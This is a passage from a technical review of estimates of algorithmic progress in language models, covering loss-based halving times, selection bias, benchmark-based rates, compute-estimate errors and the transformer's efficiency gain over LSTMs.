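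The choice of halving time also affects how much progress is attributed to better methods and how much to bigger training runs. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of the total growth in effective compute if methods improved 22,000-fold, and 53% with the preferred formula's median. The two contributions would be equal at a halving time of 5.4 months, which is well inside both intervals. Ho and colleagues conclude that scaling mattered more. In a separate breakdown of the fall in perplexity, they attribute 60 to 95% of it to scaling, but they use only the best-fit values and present the detailed figures as illustrations.

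### Why the data leave so much room

The main difficulty is working out how much of a year-to-year drop in loss came from scale and how much from better methods, because compute also grew over time.

A simplified example shows how much depends on this division. Suppose that only the data term matters, that its logarithm falls by 0.08 a year, and that training datasets grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every year. Then β + β_year must equal 0.08, and any split fits the yearly trend equally well:

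| β (credit to more data) | β_year (credit to better methods) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 5 months |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 8 months |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 25 months |
| 0.08 | 0 | never |

A larger β leaves less of the improvement attributable to better methods and makes each remaining unit of improvement equivalent to less data. The rate of progress therefore falls faster than β rises.

Ho and colleagues can separate the effect of scale from that of better methods only because models published in the same year vary a lot in size. They use these comparisons within a year to estimate the exponent β, then attribute the rest of the trend to better methods. If the exponent comes out too low, the estimated halving time is too short. Their compute-only formula, which replaces N and D with total compute, gives an exponent of 0.004 and a halving time of one to five months. They rejected this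 formula because it predicted poorly and because it treats a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ tokens as equal to one with 10¹² of each.

The estimates of the two kinds of progress are also negatively correlated across the refits, with α_year tending to be low when β_year is high. The interval for α_year includes zero, and the best fit attributes nearly all progress to more efficient use of data. Ho calls this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the progress to parameters instead, though the total for compute was much more stable. The result therefore gives little support to Patel and Han's finding that better data brought larger gains than better recipes.

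That total still depends on how one counts training data. Many older models trained on the same text dozens or even hundreds of times, but the main analysis counts each dataset once. When Ho and colleagues counted every token processed, including repeats, the median halving time fell from 6.1 to 3.0 months. The papers behind about 100 models did not state the number of passes. Assuming a single pass for these models gave a median of 1.7 months, with a 95% interval from −7.3 to 20.2 months. The same calculation in the preprint gave 9.1 months, with an interval from 4.8 to 16.9. Ho and colleagues doubt these counts, since a model learns less from text each time it is repeated. When they allowed for that and again assumed a single pass where necessary, the median was 5.8 months. Even so, it is a bad sign that data corrections could change the median from 9.1 months to 1.7.

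Finally, few of the models date from before 2017, so the early end of the trend rests on little data. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace by fitting separate rates before and after a cutoff year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, but with other cutoffs from 2016 to 2020, the two rates differed little. They do not see strong evidence of an acceleration, and say their method could miss a modest one.

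### When the growth rate may be zero

A negative halving time means that methods got worse. The −7.3 months above, for example, means that the compute needed for a given loss doubled every 7.3 months. The clearest example of a negative value comes from an attempt to measure progress without the transformer, whose estimated gain in the full dataset is roughly 7× or 10×, depending on the version. Removing the transformers left 127 models, mostly LSTMs and other recurrent networks. The preprint reports a halving time of 8.8 months for this group, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months.

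The interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months can't be read as an ordinary range around the central estimate of 8.8 months. A halving time of 34.8 months means slow progress, about 1.27× a year, while −30.6 months means slow decline, about 0.76× a year. The central estimate is equivalent to 2.6× a year, which lies outside the range between those two rates.

The cause is the division in T = ln 2/r. As the growth rate r falls toward zero, the halving time T rises toward infinity. When r is just below zero, T is large and negative, and it approaches zero as the decline gets steeper. Refits with slightly positive and slightly negative growth therefore end up at opposite ends of the list, while those with the fastest progress and the fastest decline are in the middle, where halving times are near zero. Trimming 2.5% from each end of the list removes refits with growth rates near zero and keeps those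 with the most extreme rates.

The NeurIPS version has an even stranger 90% interval for the same group, from −11.7 to 8.0 months. Taken literally, nine out of ten refits found that methods either improved by more than 2.8× a year or lost over half their efficiency every year. Ho and colleagues rightly call the estimates extremely noisy. The data cannot show whether language models without the transformer were improving quickly, slowly or not at all.

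The growth rate is a better quantity to report. In doublings per year it equals 12/T, so the two ends of the preprint's interval become 0.34 and −0.39, which are close together on either side of zero. An interval calculated from growth rates would show directly whether zero progress is plausible, and its ends would be the fastest and slowest rates. The growth rate still involves dividing by α and β, so it would become erratic if either exponent approached zero. Neither does in the full dataset, whereas α_year, one of the two terms in the numerator, can easily be zero.

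Converting the main estimate to doublings a year is harmless because nearly all refits are positive. The pooled result becomes 1.6 doublings a year, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 7.1. The fast end of the interval is the unreasonable one, which is easier to see in this form than in "2 to 22 months".

### Labs that differ within the same year

All these intervals assume that the formula is basically right. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, questions its assumption that the quality of methods depends only on the date, which makes every lab in a given year equally efficient. In reality, some labs have better methods than others, and labs decide how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

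Whitfill works through a simplified case in which models are so large that only the data term matters. He adds a term ε for how far a lab's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that year:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

An analyst who cannot observe ε fits the equation without it. If labs with larger datasets also tend to have better methods, the data and the methods both lower their losses, but the fit attributes the whole reduction to the data. This makes the estimate of β too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. If labs with better methods use less data, both errors are reversed.

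Let r be the true rate of progress, β_year/β, and g the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size. Let k be the amount by which ε tends to rise when ln D rises by 1 among models of the same year. In a very large sample, Whitfill's result can be written as

estimated β = β × (1 + k)

estimated r = (r + g)/(1 + k) − g

With k = 0 both estimates are correct. A positive k lowers the estimated rate and a negative k raises it.

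The sign of k is hard to know. Whitfill suggests that firms with the largest datasets may also have the strongest engineering, which would make k positive. But a company whose methods are good enough to lead the market with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a bigger one, which would make k negative. Selective publication could also make k negative, since a small model is more likely to merit a paper if its method is unusually good.

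To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true rate of progress in the use of data at 45% a year and generated artificial losses, with 1,000 runs for each level of correlation between ε and ln D. The standard method estimated 16.5% a year at a correlation of 0.5 and 93% at −0.5. These are continuous growth rates, so the true halving time is about 18 months, and the two estimates imply 50 and nine months. Whitfill cautions that the exact figures depend on how much labs differ, which he had to assume.

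### The possible ninefold overstatement

Some evidence suggests that the estimate overstates the rate of progress. Experiments that hold the method fixed and vary only the scale, so that labs' choices cannot distort β, give a value of around 0.37, compared with 0.040 in Ho and colleagues' preprint. Because the rate of progress is β_year/β, replacing 0.040 with 0.37 would make it about nine times slower, lengthening an eight-month halving time to six years and shrinking the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Starting from the NeurIPS version's 0.030, progress would be 12 times slower. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho nevertheless describes the criticism as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

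Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap and offered a different explanation. Two published scaling laws, one from 2020 with a small exponent for compute and one from 2022 with a much larger one, predict very different losses from each other for very small and very large models, but their slopes are similar in between. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range mostly within this middle region, so it is hard to distinguish a small exponent from a large one using these data.

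They also considered whether leaving out the floor E had lowered the exponents, and decided that it had not, because adding a floor barely changed them. This check is weaker than it seems because the fitted floor for WikiText-103 was 0.000, which made the new formula practically the same as the old one. Ignoring a real floor would lower the estimated exponent a lot. For example, if the loss is 3.0, with a floor of 1.7 and the other 1.3 falling with an exponent of 0.37, ten times more data would lower the total to about 2.25. An analyst who assumed no floor would then calculate an exponent of 0.12.

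Selection probably cannot explain the whole gap either, by Whitfill's own algebra. The ninefold figure comes from changing β while keeping β_year at its fitted value. But as in the simplified example above, a larger β also means attributing less of the progress to better methods. With the preprint's values and a true β of 0.37, β_year would be negative unless datasets had grown by less than about 12% a year. The two simulation results imply that datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year, so a β of 0.37 would mean that methods had been getting steadily worse.

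The ninefold correction is unreliable as a number, but a much smaller error in β would undermine the original estimate just as much. In the same simplified case, a true β of only 0.08, twice the fitted value, would reduce the rate of progress to zero. The full formula also has a parameter term, which would change these figures.

### Why no confidence interval covers this

If labs with better methods used less data, that pattern is present in the original dataset and, on average, in every bootstrap resample, so all the refits shift in the same direction. Collecting more models would not correct this shift. Whitfill's formulas describe an infinitely large sample, in which the interval shrinks to zero width around the wrong value. Pooling the 15 formulas does not help much either, because only those that treat transformers separately allow for any differences between labs in the same year.

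Changes in testing could cause a similar error. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. In one case they cite, splitting text into pieces of words instead of whole words lowered an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%, as much as three years of progress. In another, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data cut a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Longer context, which gives a model more of the preceding text when it predicts a word, may lower loss each year by 10 to 60% of the amount they attribute to better methods.

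Ho and colleagues argue that testing practices did not change fast enough to explain their result. When they added a term for vocabulary size, the halving time was 5.5 months, close to the original 6.1. This suggests that vocabulary size had little effect on the estimate, but it does not address the differences between labs.

Whitfill suggests two ways around the selection problem. Researchers could run experiments in which they assign the method and the amount of compute independently. Or they could estimate β from events that changed how much compute labs used without affecting the quality of their methods. He notes that the problem affects nearly every estimate based on published models, which would include the newer estimates that use benchmark scores instead of loss.

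## Estimates from capability benchmarks since 2025

Since 2025, researchers have mostly measured progress in language models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, instead of text-prediction loss. Their central estimates range from about 3× to 60× a year, compared with 3× in the loss-based study of 2024. Benchmark scores reflect some real progress that loss misses, but also some apparent reductions in compute that result only from how researchers count it.

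Most of the progress that pretraining loss does not capture comes from post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. A table in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, gives figures that Kaplan published for several models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a combined capability index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149).

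Benchmark-based rates can also include gains from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. The apparent gain of more than 30× excludes the compute used to train BERT. Training both models takes 103% of BERT's compute, so distillation saves training compute only for developers who already have the larger model or can use somebody else's.

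### One scale for 38 benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, since early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by fitting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to one formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ImageNet formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The benchmarks have enough models in common that the fit allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

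To separate better methods from more compute, the team used a second formula:

C = k × ln F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k within families of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. This avoids the selection problem in the loss-based study, where differences between labs could distort the estimated effect of scale. They then calculated b for the other models and measured its yearly rise, Δb, among frontier models. The efficiency gain per year is e^(Δb/k), which is about 6× with k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297.

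Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each:

| Family | k | Δb per year | Annual gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

The paper's overall range of 1× to 50× comes from these three intervals. A low k raises the estimate sharply, as a low β does in the loss-based study. The team distrusts the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

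Other ways of estimating k give very different rates. When the team fitted one slope to all models with known compute, k rose to 0.22 and the gain fell to 2.7× a year (1.1× to 6.5×). This is probably too low, because the fit counts some of the improvement from methods as an effect of compute. When they included release date in the regression alongside compute, the estimated gain was 20× a year (7× to 40×), implying a k of about 0.12. This regression has the same difficulty separating compute from methods as the loss-based study.

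The main estimate excludes models known to be distilled. Including them lowered it from 6× to 5×, a surprisingly small change given examples like DistilBERT. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so the "undistilled" group may also contain distilled models.

The scale also gives a rough estimate of the gain from post-training. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, and o1 at its high setting has 2.28. With k = 0.168, that difference corresponds to about 21× more training compute, even though the two models have the same loss. Epoch AI lists a gain of roughly 10× for early reasoning models on two science and mathematics benchmarks. Neither figure includes the extra compute reasoning models use to answer questions.

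Developers can also choose training data that resembles the benchmarks. To test for this, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models' capabilities on recent benchmarks that leading labs report with their capabilities on recent benchmarks that those labs do not report. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance (the p-values averaged 0.22). But 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in compute. If inflation of that size had appeared within a single year, the true gain for that year would have been about 3× instead of 6×.

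### How quickly other models catch up

The team also tried direct observation, a version of the "lines on a graph" approach that uses narrow bands of capability. Ten overlapping bands gave estimates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×. The estimate fell from 300× to 10× when the band moved from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7, a shift equal to about two months of frontier progress. The team considered the method unreliable and left it in an appendix.

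Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses essentially this method for his main result in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He calls the quantity catch-up progress, meaning how soon somebody can reach an existing level of capability with less compute. This definition counts distillation as legitimate progress, because later developers can learn from existing models. Catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier, where nobody has a better model to copy.

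Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. At every fifth point on the index, he fitted a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median slope was 16× a year. An average of the slopes, weighted by his own judgment, was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. His overall guess, which also draws on other studies, is 20× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

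The weighted average of 57× depends heavily on one threshold, a score of 45, where compute fell at a rate of 30,000× a year. Without that threshold, the average is about 25×. The median of 16× barely changes, so it is the better summary of his data.

His method is also biased at low scores. GPT-4 is the first model in the dataset to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, because earlier models lack either a score or a compute estimate. Some of those models probably passed the lower thresholds with less compute, so the lines for those thresholds start too high and fall too steeply.

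### Time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, its growth depends on compute and methods together:

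growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of efficiency)

All three growth rates are continuous, and γ is the slope of log time horizon against log compute within a model family. Estimating γ from Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave an efficiency gain of about 3.5× a year. Ho's 2026 survey for Epoch AI lists the result as 3×, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×.

The result depends on γ much as the previous one depends on k. At OpenAI, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3× a year. At those rates, a γ of 0.5 would give an efficiency gain of 3.3×, while 0.4 would give 5.9× and 0.6 would give 2.2×. A single slope fits the two model families quite well, but the curve flattens for the largest models. The researchers also inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does.

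### Ho's best guess and newer evidence

| Estimate | Gain per year | Halving time (months) | Range | What the range describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 6.6 | 2× to 40× | 95% interval, as listed by Ho |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 6× | 4.6 | 1× to 50× | Three model families |
| The same, direct observation | 10× | 3.6 | 2× to 400× | Ten capability bands |
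| The same, regression with date | 20× | 2.8 | 7× to 40× | 95% interval |
| Scher, overall guess | 20× | 2.8 | 2× to 200× | 80% subjective range |
| Ho (2026), best guess | 10× | 3.6 | 2× to 50× | 80% subjective range |

Ho's guess covers all training, including post-training, and he says it might change from one day to the next. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, 10× a year would compound to a gain of about a million-fold. He finds that hard to explain by changes in model design alone and suspects that better data account for much of it.

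Different approaches all point to gains of several times a year, which he finds somewhat reassuring. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the benchmark studies share many of the same models, two of them use Llama 3.1 to estimate the effect of scale, and Scher's compute figures come from Epoch AI, where Ho works.

The price of running models provides a somewhat more independent check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year, with better algorithms accounting for about 3×. These figures cover only the price of running models, which can fall without training becoming cheaper.

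Newer annual rates are hard to find. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's work, includes no new general estimate after Ho's essay of February 2026. AI companies have better data but rarely publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson suspects that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months and has called on them to release the figures.

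### How a one-month gap becomes 240 million-fold

To turn a saving into an annual rate, an analyst raises it to the power 12/m, where m is the number of months between the two models. The 240 million-fold figure comes from applying this formula to the fivefold saving between Grok 4 and GPT-5, with a gap of exactly one month. The models were released 29 days apart, on July 9 and August 7, 2025, and using that gap raises the result to about 630 million-fold.

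An error in the compute estimates has an even larger effect. The table shows the annual gain for a fivefold saving, and what it would be if the true saving were only half as large:

| Gap between models | Fivefold saving | 2.5-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 240 million× | 60,000× |
| 6 months | 25× | 6.3× |
| 1 year | 5× | 2.5× |
| 2 years | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| 5 years | 1.4× | 1.2× |

Even if the fivefold saving were measured perfectly, it would not mean that methods had improved fivefold in the month between the releases. OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, built their models in parallel, so the gap between releases is almost no guide to how long the better methods took to develop. The labs also differ in efficiency and in how they divide compute between stages of training.

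Fitting a line through several models reduces the problem only if they cover a long enough period. Scher's 30,000× comes from six models released within seven months. If those models were evenly spaced and each compute estimate were typically off by a factor of three, the standard error of the fitted annual gain would be a factor of about 9.5. If they were evenly spaced over 28 months instead, it would be a factor of about 1.8.

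Using only record-setting models biases the estimated gain upward, because each new record by definition uses less compute than the last. If 30 equally capable models all took the same compute to train, and estimates of that compute were typically off by a factor of two, the lowest estimate so far would keep falling as the models came out. By the thirtieth model, it would be about four times lower than the first estimate, on average. Over eight and a half months, that would look like a gain of roughly 7× a year, even with no real progress. Compute estimates for many open models are more accurate than this, but real differences in efficiency between labs have the same effect.

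Comparisons over several years are much more reliable. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which took about the same compute to train but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The implied gain is 2× to 5× a year. Over five years, a twofold error in compute would change the annual rate by only about 15%, although distillation and training data aimed at the test could still inflate the estimate.

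### If public compute estimates are too high

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, and that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish added that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the 10²⁶ figure includes post-training. Some of that year's models may have exceeded it, since Kaplan's claim covers only most of them.

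The effect on measured progress depends on which models have inflated estimates:

true saving = measured saving × (overestimate for newer model / overestimate for older model)

If outsiders overestimate the compute of both the older and the newer model by the same factor, the error cancels. If they overestimate only the newer model's compute, progress was faster than measured. For example, a measured gain of 6× a year is 36× over two years. If the newer model used only a third of the estimated compute, the true saving was 108×, or about 10× a year. If the same error was in the older model's estimate instead, the true saving was 12×, or about 3.5× a year.

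The direction of the error can also depend on the method. In Scher's analysis, an inflated estimate for the first model to reach a score makes the line fall too steeply. An inflated estimate for a later model can keep that model from counting as a record, which usually makes progress look slower.

Kaplan's figures for 2026 do not directly correct any of the published rates, because those rates come from studies of models from 2025 or earlier. A study that added the 2026 Claude models using inflated public estimates of their compute would probably underestimate the rate, unless the estimates for older models were inflated just as much. An upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is not enough to calculate the size of the error. Outsiders who infer a model's compute from its performance also have to assume how efficient its developer is, which is what these studies are meant to measure.

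## The transformer: a gain of seven, 77 or several hundred

Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. The standard kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which learned gates control what the memory keeps and discards. The transformer replaces this memory with attention layers that compare each token directly with all the earlier ones, so it can reach a token 500 positions back as easily as the previous one.

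Estimates of how much training compute the transformer saved range from about 7× to several hundred. Researchers have measured the gain on different tasks, against different older networks and at very different amounts of compute, and each of these choices can change the estimate severalfold. The gain also depends on context length. The transformer has a larger advantage on long texts because a recurrent network has to compress all the earlier text into a small, fixed-size memory.

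### Translation: 61× or 9×

The oldest estimate comes from Hernandez and Brown, who compared the original transformer with Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014, on a standard English-to-French translation test. Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but it matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through its training, after roughly 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Dividing Seq2Seq's training compute by that figure gives a gain of 61×.

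They also compared the transformer with GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system from 2016, and found a gain of 9×. Training GNMT took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the larger transformer matched its translation quality 68% of the way through a run of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The two comparisons use different levels of translation quality, so they don't show that GNMT was seven times as efficient as Seq2Seq. But the 61× gain over Seq2Seq includes progress that other researchers made between 2014 and 2016, so 9× is closer to what the transformer added to the methods of its day.

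In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used the training compute figures in the original transformer paper to estimate a gain of 20× to 50×. The low end compares the smaller transformer with an earlier system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, about 23 times as much. The high end compares the larger transformer with one that took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 52 times as much. That second system was an ensemble, which combined the predictions of several separately trained convolutional networks. The 50× is therefore not a gain over the LSTM, and some of it comes from training several models instead of one. The calculation may also understate the gain, because it counts the transformer's whole training run, and the transformer may have caught up with the older system well before the end.

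Sanderson and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage mainly to parallelism. A recurrent network must process tokens one after another, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. The compute attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, which they say makes it impractical at low compute but worthwhile at high compute. Parallel work can be spread over many chips, which is a good explanation of why labs were able to train very large transformers. But doing operations at the same time does not reduce their number, so parallelism is a poor explanation of a gain measured in FLOP, and such a measurement leaves out part of the transformer's practical value.

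Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60× for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and describe their own figure for 2017 as slightly larger. The 60× seems to be the translation result that Ho and colleagues quote from Hernandez and Brown. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is much lower.

### A 5% lower loss across published models

Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the models in their dataset, 103 of which were transformers. They added a single factor to their formula that multiplies the predicted loss of every transformer. The fitted factor lowers the loss by 5.4%, with a 90% interval of 3.8% to 6.9%. They then calculated how much less compute a transformer would need to match the loss of another design.

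| Version | Gain at 10²² FLOP | Gain at 10²⁵ FLOP | Type of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 6.6× (3.2× to 28.2×) | 7.2× (3.3× to 45.7×) | 95% |
| NeurIPS | 8.4× (4.2× to 19.5×) | 9.6× (4.3× to 34.5×) | 90% |

The ranges in the later version are narrower partly because they are 90% intervals. That version's concluding summary still gives the preprint's range of 3× to 46×. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 9.6× is about 23% of the estimated 22,000-fold gain from all methods, or nearly two years of average progress.

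A cut of 5.4% in loss is equivalent to so much compute because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. In a simplified formula where loss is proportional to C^(−x), the gain is

(1/0.946)^(1/x).

With x = 0.025 this comes to 9.2×, close to the published figure. With x = 0.05, roughly the exponent that Ho and colleagues report for their main formula, it is only 3.0×. The estimate, like their overall rate of progress, is therefore sensitive to the fitted exponent. If the true exponent is higher, as controlled experiments suggest, the same 5.4% corresponds to a much smaller compute gain.

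The fitted values also look odd together. With the transformer term, they imply that all other methods improved with a halving time of about 3.4 months. Without it, the best-fit halving time for all methods, including the transformer, is 6.6 months. Crediting the transformer separately should leave less progress for other methods, but the shorter halving time implies more. The fit evidently doesn't separate the two contributions reliably, and the problem is worse than the width of the intervals suggests. When the team added the transformer term to its alternative formulas, most gave results similar to the main one, but three gave notably larger gains.

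This method also cannot show whether the transformer's lead grows with scale, because the formula applies the same percentage cut to small and large transformers. The gain rises only from 8.4× to 9.6× over a thousandfold increase in compute. The comparison group contains recurrent networks and other competing models published up to 2023, many of which had improved since 2017. The 9.6× is therefore an average gain over the transformer's contemporaries across several years, not a gain over one fixed LSTM.

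### The LSTM scaling experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs themselves: transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million. They trained every model on C4, a public collection of web text, using 40 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at four or more sizes of each design and used the trend to choose it for the other sizes. To describe how each design improves with compute, they subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results.

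The transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9× at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer can reach with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29× near the lowest loss the experiment could reach. These figures are for a modern transformer with several later refinements, which account for about 1.3× of the total. Both figures come from fitted curves. Individual training runs give 5.9× at a loss of 5.3, so even the smaller figure is somewhat uncertain.

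The larger estimates are extrapolations. Extending the curves to the compute of large models gives the early transformer a gain of 77× at 2017 levels of compute and 352× at 2023 levels. The 352× figure assumes that developers kept using the 2020 rule for choosing a model's size. Switching to compute-optimal scaling multiplies that gain by 3.7, for a total of about 1,300×.

The paper's first version, from November 2025, had different numbers:

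| Gain over the LSTM | First version (2025) | Revised version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Modern transformer at a lower loss | 26× | 29× |
| Early transformer at 2017 compute | 91× | 77× |
| Early transformer at 2023 compute | 725× | 352× |

The measured gains rose by 26% at the small end of the compute range and 12% at the large end, but the extrapolation to 2023 fell by half. The uneven rise made the line between the two measurements slightly flatter, which puts it far lower at 2023 compute.

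### How a small error grows over five orders of magnitude

Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−b) for the transformer and C^(−a) for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with C. The gain is then

G = K × C^s, with s = b/a − 1,

where K is a constant. If the exponents are equal, s is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the transformer's exponent is even slightly higher, the gain grows without limit.

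The paper's other figures imply an s of about 0.34, because Gundlach and colleagues report that the gain over the LSTM rises by 63% a year while compute rises 4.2-fold a year. The transformer's fitted exponent was 0.094 in the paper's first version, so with this s the LSTM's exponent would be about 0.070.

The next table starts from a gain of 29× at 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly the edge of the experiment, and extends it to 10²² FLOP with slightly different exponents for the LSTM:

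| Error in the LSTM's exponent | s | Growth in the gain from 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP | Gain at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | 0.22 | 12× | 360× |
| 5% too low | 0.28 | 24× | 700× |
| None | 0.34 | 50× | 1,450× |
| 5% too high | 0.41 | 113× | 3,300× |
| 10% too high | 0.49 | 278× | 8,100× |

A 10% error in the exponent in either direction, or 0.007, produces a range of more than twentyfold. The range is this wide because s is the difference between two similar numbers, so a 5% change in the LSTM's exponent changes s by about a fifth. Extrapolating over five powers of ten then magnifies that change.

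The experiment covers too narrow a range of compute to fix the exponent that precisely. In the first version, the fits used only results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward. The largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The fits therefore span little more than one order of magnitude of compute.

"The gain at 10²² FLOP" is also ambiguous, because it depends on which model has that budget. In the table, the transformer has it, and an LSTM would need 1,450 times as much compute to match it. If the LSTM has 10²² FLOP instead, a transformer can match it with about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a gain of 230×. Both gains come from the same pair of curves, and they differ sixfold because the gain changes with scale.

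At 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Ho and colleagues used for the frontier models of their time, the same line gives a gain of about 15,000×, compared with their 9.6×. Neither estimate is very reliable. Ho and colleagues' formula leaves out nearly all growth in the transformer's lead, while the power-law estimate is right only if the lead keeps growing at the same pace for eight orders of magnitude beyond the experiment.

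The translation results provide a rough test of the line at intermediate scales. The transformer matched Seq2Seq after about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, where the line predicts a gain of 55× and Hernandez and Brown found 61×. It matched GNMT after 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the line predicts about 160× and they found 9×. Translation is a different task from predicting web text, so the close agreement for Seq2Seq could be luck. Still, the GNMT result shows that a better recurrent network can cancel much of the gain's growth with scale.

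### Was the LSTM good enough?

The most important objection to the experiment is that its LSTM may have been a weak baseline at larger sizes. It had a single layer at every size, while the transformers grew from two layers to 16 as they got wider. Gundlach and colleagues chose one layer because earlier work had found it best for an LSTM of about 10 million parameters, and because their own tests with two layers gave noticeably worse results at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried. These findings justify the choice for the models they trained, but they are little evidence about an LSTM with a million times more compute, since even the earlier work found that the best number of layers rises slowly with size. A developer in 2023 who had only LSTMs would surely have tried deeper ones.

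The LSTM may also be less well tuned than the transformer. The team put the same effort into tuning both designs, but the transformer's settings draw on years of work by the whole field, and very few people have studied how to scale an LSTM. The transformer's exponent of 0.094 is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found with the same tokenizer. Gundlach and colleagues have no comparable check for the LSTM, and they accept that better settings at every size might narrow the gap or change its slope.

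The transformer's measured gain depends heavily on how well the LSTM is tuned. The recommended settings for LSTMs in 2017 included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing a small dataset. When the team removed dropout, the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. With an exponent of 0.070, that is equivalent to about seven times more compute, nearly as large as the transformer's whole measured gain at small scale. The team used the LSTM without dropout in its comparison, but if a similar improvement remains undiscovered, the 7.9× is far too high.

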